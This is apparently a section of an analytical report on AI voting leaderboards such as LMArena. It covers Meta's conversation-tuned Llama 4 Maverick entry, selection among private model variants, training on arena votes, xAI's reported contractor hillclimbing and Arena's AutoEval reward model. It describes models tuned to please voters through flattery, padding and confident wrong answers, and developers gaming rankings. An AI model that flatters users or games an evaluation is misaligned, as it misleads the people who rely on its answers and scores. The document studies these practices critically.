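An experiment would avoid most of this problem. Researchers could take a working app that does only what the user asked, make a second version with working extras, and have people vote between the two. Since the rest of the app would stay the same, the second version's share of the votes would measure how much voters like the extras. About 1,050 decided votes would be enough to detect a 55% preference.

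## The Llama 4 Maverick case

Something close to that experiment happened by accident on the chat leaderboard in April 2025. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and released a different version to the public. The tuned version ranked second, and the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. This is the clearest known case of a developer tuning a model to a voting board, though it involved written answers, not apps.

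### The events of April 2025

Meta announced two models, the smaller Scout and the larger Maverick, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) on Saturday 5 April. Both were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. In launch text that Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

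According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), TechCrunch first reported that Meta's own materials described the entry as "optimized for conversationality". So people who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that earned the score. The Decoder (2025) reported that testers had already noticed the model behaving very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

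LMArena responded within three days of the release. The Verge dates its statement to two days after the release, while the copy in Willison (2025) is dated 8 April. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and promised to add the released version to the board and update its policies.

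The released version of Maverick was on the leaderboard by 11 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The article also quoted a user who had scrolled down to 32nd place to find Maverick. The Decoder confirmed the rank on 12 April.

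Neither outlet gave the released version's score, so the 30 places can't be converted into a win rate. The Decoder also warned that the differences between models were often marginal, so a modest change in votes could have moved a model many places.

The released model was competitive on standard tests despite placing 32nd on the leaderboard. It scored 49 on an index of seven tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The votes measured something different from the tests, and the tuned version stood out with voters.

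### What the tuned version did

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring the personality of AI models, includes a comparison of the two versions trait by trait. A positive number means that the leaderboard version showed the trait more than the released one, and a negative number means that it showed the trait less:

| Trait | Leaderboard version compared with released version |
|---|---|
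| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Expresses more emotion | 0.87 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More concise | −0.75 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.02 |

The two versions differed greatly in manner but refused requests about equally often. The small negative number for output format suggests that the version voters liked followed users' specified formats slightly less closely.

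Readers could see the same habits in the published battles. A commenter on the blog of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that almost every answer opened with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" and that simple questions often got replies of 1,000 words or more, full of emojis and needless lists. The comment is hostile and comes from one person, but it matches the measured traits. The commenter also guessed that the answers were long because a user may overlook a mistake in the middle of a long answer but will notice it in the first line.

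In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, someone asked the tuned model "what time is it?" It replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but did not answer the question. A model with no clock could have said so in one sentence. Surge AI does not report how the user voted.

Surge AI does report the vote in another battle, about cake pans, but does not name the models. The winning answer said a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out the difference. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. This shows that a voter can prefer a worse answer, but not that Maverick gained from such votes.

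The evidence on Maverick itself is a journalist's overall impression of the published battles. In Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, the journalist was baffled that users consistently preferred answers that were often incorrect and too long, but gave no count, so it is hard to know how often a wrong answer beat a right one.

Surge AI makes a stronger claim about LMArena's voters in general. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if voters had chosen at random. Such a high rate seems unlikely across the whole site. Votes on BigCodeArena matched those of experienced programmers at least 80% of the time, though users there could run the code. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid voters are unreliable.

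### How many votes the manner was worth

LMArena's style control, which adjusts scores for style, partly shows how much style helped the tuned version of Maverick. The Decoder reported that the model fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points, when style control was on. The drop from 1417 to 1307 does not measure how much its style added, because style control changes every model's score.

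Style control lowered the tuned version by three places, while the released version ranked 30 places lower. If the correction had removed all the advantage the tuned version gained from how it wrote, most of the gap between the two versions would have to come from better answers.

But style control at the time covered only length and formatting, and much of what Meta changed was tone. When LMArena's researchers also corrected for emojis and tone, the tuned Maverick again dropped in rank while Claude 3.7 rose. In the raw results behind this correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%.

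On the 400-point scale, a 64% win rate is worth about

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 100 \text{ points.}$$

If tone alone caused the difference, a model that was always very positive would have that advantage over an equally good model that was always neutral. The true figure is probably smaller, since cheerful answers may also be better. Even half that advantage would move a model up many places on a board where neighbouring models have similar scores.

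Because it was trained for conversation, the tuned version may also have been better at understanding vague questions or keeping track of a long exchange, which voters would be right to reward. The published figures do not separate any such gains from the effects of flattery and padding.

### Meta's defence

Meta did not deny that it had entered a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and called the entry a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". By that account, the high score was a by-product of making a good chat model, which is possible, since a company with a consumer assistant has its own reasons to want a friendly model. Meta's announcement did not explain how it had tuned the model, and the explanation is less convincing because Meta promoted the score without releasing that version.

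Al-Dahle denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained its models on benchmark test questions, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to early problems in the software that ran the models. Such problems may have lost the released version some votes in its first week, but they would not explain why it gave users fewer compliments.

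Meta's best defence is that LMArena had not explicitly forbidden custom entries, as The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both pointed out. heise online added that Meta had correctly put "Experimental" in the name. However, the name did not make clear that the released model was different, and Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed the entry reflected the public release. Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the results fake.

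The defence is right about testing but weaker on the public leaderboard. Under its policy last updated on 31 May 2024, LMSYS (2024) let developers test unreleased models under an alias, then gave them the score privately and removed the model from the site. The public leaderboard was only for models that outsiders could use through open weights, an API or a public service. Under those rules, Meta could test its chat version, but the score of 1417 should have stayed private until Meta released that version.

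LMArena shares the responsibility because it ran the leaderboard. It acknowledged that it had "helped Meta with pre-release testing for Llama 4", according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, which covered *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). That paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before the launch. In its reply, LMArena maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick.

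### What the rules require since

LMArena's first changes did not directly address a mismatch between the tested model and the released one. The *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, required models on the board to be "generally available to the public" and confirmed that developers could test several variants before a release. The version dated 8 September 2025 added that a score based on votes from before the release would count as preliminary until enough new votes came in.

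By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included an explicit rule for developers who list a model shortly before releasing it. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days.

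Arena's newer text, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and also requires the model to be available globally. It omits a sentence from the earlier versions that let developers choose a system prompt for a public model. That could matter because a system prompt can make a model chattier without changing the model itself.

These rules would have barred Meta's entry in the form it took. To get an early listing, Meta would have had to promise in writing to release the chat version. If it had tested the chat version under an alias and then released the plain one, new votes on the plain version would have had to confirm the score. Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it would detect a difference between two versions, which is harder when a developer keeps the weights private.

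The current rules let a developer tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases the same model. Meta could comply by publishing the chat version and listing that. The release requirement makes the ranking less misleading, since people can use the model they see on the board, but it may also increase the effect on users. In 2025 the long, flattering answers stayed mostly on the leaderboard, whereas now a developer who wants a score from such answers has to release the model that writes them.

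### Whether the same could happen with web apps

WebDev Arena had been open for four months when Meta announced Llama 4, but the disputed score came from the chat board. The case therefore doesn't show whether any developer has entered a specially tuned model on the WebDev board. Arena's policy is weak evidence either way because it gives no examples of violations on any board.

The incentive to tune a model for voters is similar on chat and app leaderboards, since a high place on either is good publicity, but the methods would have to differ. An app can't easily flatter its user, and it would use colour, animation and extra panels in place of emojis and bold text. Padding is also riskier in an app, because an unnecessary feature can break it. A developer who tuned a model for app voters would also have to teach it to write working code, which would help every user.

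Researchers could check the WebDev board for a mismatch between a leaderboard entry and the released model with a comparison much like the one in *Feedback Forensics*. They would give both models the same requests and count the features, animations and lines of code in each app. Both models would need the same tools and system prompt, because Arena's test of its output format showed that the set-up alone can change a score.

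## Picking the best of many private variants

A developer can raise its place on a voting leaderboard without training a model on votes. It can test several private variants (unreleased versions under aliases) and release the one that scores best. The effect on the developer's ranking and on the released model depends on whether the variants' scores differ by luck or because voters really prefer some of them.

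### Counting the variants

The count of Meta's 27 private variants before Llama 4 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the board. They disclosed this and said they had started investigating because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

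LMArena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so the researchers wrote a program that collected about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025. It asked the unnamed models in each battle "Who are you?" A typical reply was "Llama, trained by Meta." The site discards conversations like these, so they did not affect the ranking. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main text board. They found another 16 from Meta on the board for image questions, bringing Meta's total to 43.

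The method is approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and two of the 27 models attributed to Meta were identified from a single reply each. But LMArena's later published list of what it considered the paper's factual errors did not include the count of 27.

### Unequal shares of the data

More variants also bring in more data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every request the site sends to that model. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

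Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 models under fully open-source licences received 8.9%. One reason is that some models appeared much more often. On 31 January 2025, a private Google variant called "enigma" was in 52 (34%) of the 152 battles the researchers collected. The highest daily rate for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. These daily rates are rough because each is based on between 100 and about 200 battles.

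In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama when it put the share of open models at 8.8%. LMArena gave the official figure as 40.9%. The revised paper lists both kinds, and they add up to 38.6%, so little of that disagreement remains. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

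The data are useful partly because users repeat prompts. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's. Repetition was heavier on WebDev Arena because many users clicked its sample prompts.

### The ArenaHard experiment

To estimate how useful the Arena data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies differed only in the share of training data from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own examples of instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual work.

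The researchers then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts that LMArena's team had selected from real users' requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
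| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against one opponent more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. On the 400-point scale, that increase is worth about 205 points, about 154 of which come from the step from no Arena data to 30%. The result doesn't show that the data can double a model's Arena score, although Reiter interpreted it that way in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*.

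LMArena replied that the experiment isn't reliable evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI rather than by human voters. Singh and colleagues had pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's human rankings. That correlation shows how well the test ranks models in general, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with people as it did with GPT-4o. A gain of 205 points with human voters would be surprising.

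The researchers cite the flat MMLU scores as evidence that the model had learned to do well on Arena without getting better overall. This evidence is weak, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the quality of explanations or code. The experiment does show that training on a modest amount of Arena data, without tuning the recipe, made a model much better at pleasing a judge on Arena-style prompts.

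### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of choosing among variants. They assumed that the true scores of a developer's variants follow a bell curve centered on 1200, drew between 1 and 50 variants at random, and kept the highest score. They repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. With ten variants, the best score was about 100 points above the average.

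LMArena objected in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this simulation uses no battles or votes and that its result depends entirely on the width of the bell curve, which the researchers chose. The mathematics of picking a maximum shows that the objection is correct.

Let $F(x)$ be the chance that one variant scores below $x$. If the variants are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them score below $x$ is $F(x)^N$, which is smaller. The best score therefore tends to be higher than a typical one, and its expected lead over the average $\mu$ is

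$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] - \mu = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx.$$

For a bell curve, this integral equals a number $c_N$ times the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the scores are spread. $c_N$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first ten variants add more benefit than the next forty.

Picking the best of ten variants would gain a developer 100 points only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. An appendix to the revised paper reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 and a gain of about 41 points from ten. The main text still gives a gain of 100 points from ten. Neither the 50-point nor the 100-point gain was measured on the site, because only LMArena and the developers know how widely the private scores were spread.

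### Luck alone

The smallest possible benefit comes from entering the same model several times. The scores then differ only because different users voted, and Singh and colleagues derive the size of that error. For $n$ votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points.}$$

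With 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical entries would score about $2.25 \times 6.3 \approx 14$ points too high. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real battle data, gave about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The paper's appendix gives 17.7 because it uses the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $c_N$, which is too high when $N$ is only 50. With 2.25 instead, the two sides' estimates of the effect of luck are only a few points apart.

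The published margins for web apps give similar results. On the WebDev board of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a margin of ±16 after 2,042 votes. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation is about 8.2 points. If a developer tested ten identical variants with about that many votes each, the highest-scoring one would be about 13 points too high, and with 27 variants it would be about 16 points too high. The Alibaba model had a margin of ±6 after 25,449 votes. With that margin, the highest of 27 would be only about 6 points too high.

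Cohere tried this on the real site in March 2025. It entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that can read images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the paper had left out the margins of error. It gave these as ±27 for the higher copy and about ±20 for the lower one, whose score it listed as 1054. With those margins, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

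LMArena is right that the test does not show unreliable scoring. But the researchers knew that the models were the same, and they were arguing that a developer could publish the luckier score. With so few votes, that score ranked four places higher than the other.

They also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered as final candidates. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If the margins of error were like the smaller model's, the 38-point gap would be a little more than twice its standard error, so at least part of it was probably real. But the researchers describe these as the highest and lowest scores they obtained, so the usual gap may have been smaller.

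### Real differences between variants

Developers rarely have a reason to enter identical models. Their variants differ in training data, settings or instructions, so some really are more popular with voters than others. The spread of the measured scores then combines the real differences with the luck of the votes:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

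If $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use in their appendix, and the noise is 8.2 points, as on the WebDev board, the total standard deviation is 21.6 points. The best of 27 variants would then score about 43 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 86% of the variance ($400/467$) and, on average, 86% of the winner's lead.

| Variants tested | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Part due to real differences | Part due to luck |
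|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 27 | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| 50 | 49 | 42 | 7 |

After the winner's release, new users vote on it, and the earlier luck doesn't affect their votes. If Arena counted only these votes, the best of 27 variants would lose about 6 points on average and keep the other 37. More votes would make the 37 points more certain without reducing them.

Singh and colleagues attribute the whole lead to selection bias and stress that it persists however many votes come in. In its note, LMArena accuses them of confusing luck with real differences between variants. It agrees that luck distorts a score, but regards the real differences as "not a problem", because helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

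LMArena has the better argument on accuracy. If the developer releases the winning variant, the score correctly reflects how much voters like the model that people can use. The complaint about fairness still holds, because a competitor that had equally good variants but tested only one would score 37 points lower on average.

Readers of the leaderboard also lose information. LMArena first replied to criticism by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that this reply did not address cherry-picking. He wanted a note beside each top model saying how many variants the developer had tried and how the others had scored. A family of models that all score well is stronger evidence of a good developer than one high score among many mediocre ones.

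### Who could test, and what changed

The paper accuses LMArena of favouring a few large developers through an unstated policy. LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

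Cohere's nine tests show that a smaller company could get access if it asked. But Cohere had entered no private variants before its researchers learned that others were doing so, and they found no private variants from academic labs. The rules also did not explicitly allow entering several variants at once, since LMArena promised in its reply to add this. Private testing was still common, and by its second anniversary LMArena had counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with more than 400 public models. If those tests include all 43 of Meta's variants, Meta accounted for up to one in seven.

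LMArena made three promises in its reply and has largely kept them:

| Promise in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| State explicitly that all developers may test several variants | The policy of mid-2025 included this, and the current one still does |
| Mark which models it has retired | A public list began on 15 June 2025 |
| Label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in, if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel | Since September 2025 the label, now "preliminary", has applied to every model tested anonymously, but until "enough" new votes come in |

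The rule on preliminary scores is broader than LMArena had promised, because it applies even to a developer that tested one variant. It is also vaguer, since nobody outside can check what counts as enough. The policy doesn't specify whether Arena drops the earlier votes. If a model keeps 2,000 lucky votes and gains 2,000 new ones, the boost from luck falls by only about half. Arena has dropped earlier votes at least once. According to its changelog, on 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's Code Arena score from votes cast on or after 1 July, without giving a reason.

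Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. Under the current policy, variants' scores instead stay private, and the only limit on their number is what the system can handle. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

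The rules on data have become looser in one respect. In mid-2025, a developer testing an unreleased model could receive up to 20% of the votes. The current text has no such limit, and according to it, Arena shares conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models.

### Selection moves a model toward voters' tastes

LMArena's changes don't affect the part of a winner's lead that comes from real voter preference, and LMArena doesn't think they should. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if private testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on what those preferences are, because picking the top-scoring variant favors whatever voters prefer.

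Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 27 variants of a coding model that differ only in how many unrequested features they add to a web app. The average variant adds four, with a standard deviation of two, and voters reward each extra feature with 10 points. The variants' true scores then have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the table above. The winner's real lead of 37 points over the average variant corresponds to 3.7 more features, so the developer releases a model that adds nearly eight.

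A company can increase the number of features in the apps its model builds without intending to, or even counting them, by picking the variant with the highest score. If it builds the next set of variants from the winner and picks again, the number could rise further with each release.

In practice the variants would also differ in other ways. If half of the variance in their true scores came from extra features and half from having fewer bugs, each would account for about 18 points of the winner's lead. The winning app would work better and also contain more than voters had asked for, but its score would not show how much of the lead came from each.

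Whether picking the best variant favours more or fewer extra features depends on how each one affects votes, which nobody has measured. If voters don't care about extras, choosing among variants leaves the number of extras unchanged on average. If extras often break, selection favours models that add fewer. Many developers also weigh other tests when they choose. Singh and colleagues describe the final choice as a compromise between candidates that each do well on different tasks, and say a clear lead on a voting board can decide it. Weighing other tests would make the shift toward voters' tastes smaller than in the example.

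### Private variants on the web app boards

The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from chat and image questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out LMArena's code leaderboards, and cite two: Copilot Arena and RepoChat Arena, a board for questions about software repositories. They do not mention WebDev Arena, although it was open throughout the months when they collected battles. ArenaHard doesn't supply the missing evidence about web apps, because it compares written answers and not running apps.

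However, developers almost certainly test unreleased models on the web app boards. According to Arena's changelog, the WebDev ranking included GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to the Code Arena ranking on 30 September 2026, the day Google announced it. Arena's policy is to list a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. In the first half of 2026 the whole WebDev board gained only about 1,800 votes a day, so a new model would have needed more than half of a typical day's battles to qualify in one day. Most of Argon's votes must therefore have come before the announcement, unless traffic had grown several times over by the autumn.

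Early voting on one version of a model doesn't show that Google or OpenAI chose it from many. Neither Arena nor the developers have published how many variants of any model competed on the web app boards, or how far apart their scores were. If Arena released those two numbers, even without naming the variants, outsiders could calculate how much selection adds to a WebDev score. If it also released the apps, they could check whether the winning variants built more than the losing ones.

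## How developers use arena results in training

A developer can pick its best model variant using only a score for each one, but training a model toward voters' tastes requires more detailed material, such as requests like the ones voters send, examples of winning apps, or a program that predicts which app will win. Developers can get all of these for web apps, and several clearly care about their place on the leaderboards. Outsiders know much less about how much any developer trains to rank higher.

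### Signs that developers aim at the boards

The evidence comes partly from developers, partly from journalists and partly from what outsiders can work out from dates and scores:

| What happened | Type of board | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google promoted its May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its place on WebDev Arena | Web apps | Developer's own statement |
| Meta quoted a score of 1417 when it launched Llama 4 | Chat | Developer's own statement |
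| Tencent collected votes on an internal copy of Code Arena | Web apps | Developer's own statement |
| Contractors worked to raise the rank of xAI's model Grok | Web apps | Press report |
| OpenAI and Google had models tested by voters before launch | Web apps | Inference from the dates on which the models joined the board |

According to The Next Web (2026), developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings in their launch announcements. This describes Arena's rankings as a whole, so it's unclear how often they cite the web app board. The announcements show that rankings matter to the companies' marketing, but they are poor evidence that developers use the rankings in training, because a company whose model ranked first simply by being good at web apps would advertise that too.

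Testing a model on a public leaderboard can also publicize it. Google tested an unreleased image model on LMArena under the alias "Nano-Banana", and on 27 August 2025 Arena used that alias in the headline of its post introducing the released model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

In *Investing in LMArena*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2025) claimed that frontier developers release a model on the site when they need to know if it "actually works". He also called WebDev Arena and similar boards the de facto standard for judging code generation. The firm had a financial interest in both claims being true.

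Tencent's researchers used their internal votes to check a benchmark, which is different from training on them. But a company with its own copy of the site can collect votes on two versions of a model whenever it likes, without Arena or its rivals seeing the result.

### The xAI contractors

The most direct report of a developer trying to raise its rank on a web app leaderboard is a July 2025 Business Insider article about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It said that contractors working through Scale AI, a training data supplier, were assigned to raise Grok's rank on WebDev Arena and beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later summary by AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, says the aim was a better coding rank for Grok 3, and that Outlier, Scale's freelance platform, "allegedly" supplied prompts that mirrored WebDev Arena's tasks.

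Critics called this "hillclimbing", which means changing a system step by step and keeping whatever raises its score. They warned that it can fit a model too closely to a public test. LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model.

There is a good case for his view. A model learns to build web apps partly from examples, which somebody has to write or choose. A voting board also has no answer key that a developer could copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hard to match, since its 347-point lead over GPT-4o was enough to win about 88 of 100 battles between them. A model that far behind would first have to learn to write apps that run, which would benefit any user.

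The critics' case is stronger for WebDev Arena than for a board where every request is new, because so many WebDev Arena users clicked the sample prompts on the front page. If contractors practised on similar prompts, they were practising on a large part of the test. Contractors trying to beat a particular rival in a short vote also have more reason to add unrequested features that might impress the voter than contractors trying to make a useful app.

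A model can learn to imitate apps that contractors wrote or improved, or a developer can use contractors' comparisons between apps to train a reward model. AI CERTs doesn't specify which of these happened with Grok, or whether the contractors' instructions called for more features or more polish.

It is also unclear whether the work succeeded. Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* reported that xAI's next model, Grok 4, ranked third on LMArena overall and for text. Those rankings come from written answers, so they can't confirm an improvement in web apps. The case shows one developer reportedly trying to climb the web app board, but the evidence is press reporting, with no account from xAI itself.

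### Public votes

Any developer can train on the votes that Arena has published. *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a note by Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, points out that Arena has released large sets of conversations with users' preferences. Arena also ran a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition site, to predict which answer a user would prefer. A program that does this well is a reward model, which a developer could use to train another model.

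Sacra argues that these releases teach developers "the scoring function, not just the underlying user need", but it names no developer that has used them this way. The best evidence that using them this way works is Cohere's ArenaHard experiment, although it used chat answers and an AI judge.

Far fewer public comparisons are available for web apps. WebDev Arena and BigCodeArena together have only about 15,000, and not all of those are about web apps. A large developer could pay contractors for that many, so the public sets probably matter most to small companies and academic researchers.

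### Paid evaluations

On 16 September 2025, LMArena opened a paid service called AI Evaluations for AI developers and other businesses. Customers get a detailed evaluation based on users' feedback, with agreed delivery dates, and "representative samples" of the feedback so that they can check the results.

Those samples make the service more useful for training than a public rank, which doesn't show a developer what to change. The developer's staff can read the requests in a sample of lost battles, open both apps and look for a pattern. If the losing apps tend to look plain, the developer can collect examples of attractive apps, train on them and order another evaluation. The votes then affect the model even if they never enter its training data. LMArena's announcement doesn't specify how large the samples are or whether customers may train on them directly.

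In the press release for its January funding round, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". This is the clearest statement about named developers, but it comes from the company selling the service, and "improve" could mean several things, from fixing bugs to choosing between variants to training on the votes. In its own post about the round, Arena said its first evaluation product had created demand for "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data", among other things, so customers seem to want more than scores.

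The paid evaluations cover software engineering, among other fields. When Arena added databases and logins to Code Arena in July 2026, it listed AI developers among the intended users, along with programmers and entrepreneurs.

Design Arena, a smaller rival, has a similar business. According to Sacra, the site is free for its roughly 5.3 million users, and most of its revenue comes from AI developers who buy private evaluations and preference data. That data includes the users' votes, and training a reward model is an obvious use for them.

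### AutoEval

Human votes take days to collect. On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to estimate a new model's score in under an hour. It covers text, images and Code Arena. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes to give each answer a single number, $r$, based on the request and the answer. To predict a vote, AutoEval compares the numbers for two answers:

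$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that $r$ belongs to one answer and $\xi$ to a whole model.

To score a new model, AutoEval takes real requests from the site, each with an answer from another model. The new model answers the same requests, and the reward model compares each pair of answers. If it gives the new model's chess game 0.9 and its opponent's 0.5, the formula turns the 0.4 gap into about a 60% chance of winning, so the new model gets 0.6 of a win and its opponent gets 0.4. Arena then adds these partial votes to the human votes on other models and calculates scores as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

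Arena tested AutoEval by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scoring models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In pairs drawn from more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. With a 10-point gap, the better model wins only about 51.4% of battles.

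AutoEval can rank models this well even if it often mispredicts individual votes, because random errors largely cancel out over many battles. A consistent bias towards one kind of answer does not cancel out, but AutoEval's ranking will still match the voters' if they share that bias. The high correlation is therefore evidence that AutoEval reproduces voters' overall preferences, including any taste for elaborate apps.

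Arena doesn't report these results separately for code. They probably come more from the text board than from the WebDev board, where many scores have margins of error wider than 10 points. The reward model for code also has less data to learn from. The WebDev board had 391,241 votes in June 2026, while Arena trained its image model on over 3 million comparisons. Arena reports that its text reward model predicts preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading AI models acting as judges, but it gives no such figure for code.

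Arena acknowledges that coding is harder to judge, because a reward model has to account for the code's correctness and technical quality, the look of the interface and the user's experience. Arena does not explain how the model learns about technical quality from voters who may never open the code. It could be adding automatic tests or expert ratings, which would make the score less dependent on what voters can see.

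One use Arena suggests is choosing the most promising models from a large pool before paying for a full round of human votes. This would make it cheaper to test many private variants. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, the best of 27 would lead the average by about 40 points and the best of 100 by about 50, assuming perfect measurement, so the extra 73 variants would add only about 10 points. Speed could matter more than the number of variants, because a developer who gets results in an hour can build new variants from the winner and test them the same day.

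The gains would be smaller in practice. A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach across models from many companies than across variants of a single model, which may differ by only a few points. Arena considers models within 5 points of each other indistinguishable, even with human votes.

Arena doesn't mention training as a use of AutoEval. Developers could use it that way if they saw a score for every app, because they could then reward the model for each high-scoring one, which is how they normally use reward models in training. A single score per model would only help them choose between finished versions. Developers don't need Arena's model to score apps in training, though. Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models rank in the top ten on Code Arena, has its own automatic judge for frontend work.

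### Arena's revenue and neutrality

Arena has grown quickly on the money that developers and other businesses pay for evaluations. Its latest funding round, which IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reported on 9 October 2026, valued it at $3.1 billion:

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid service yet |
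| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Over $30 million |
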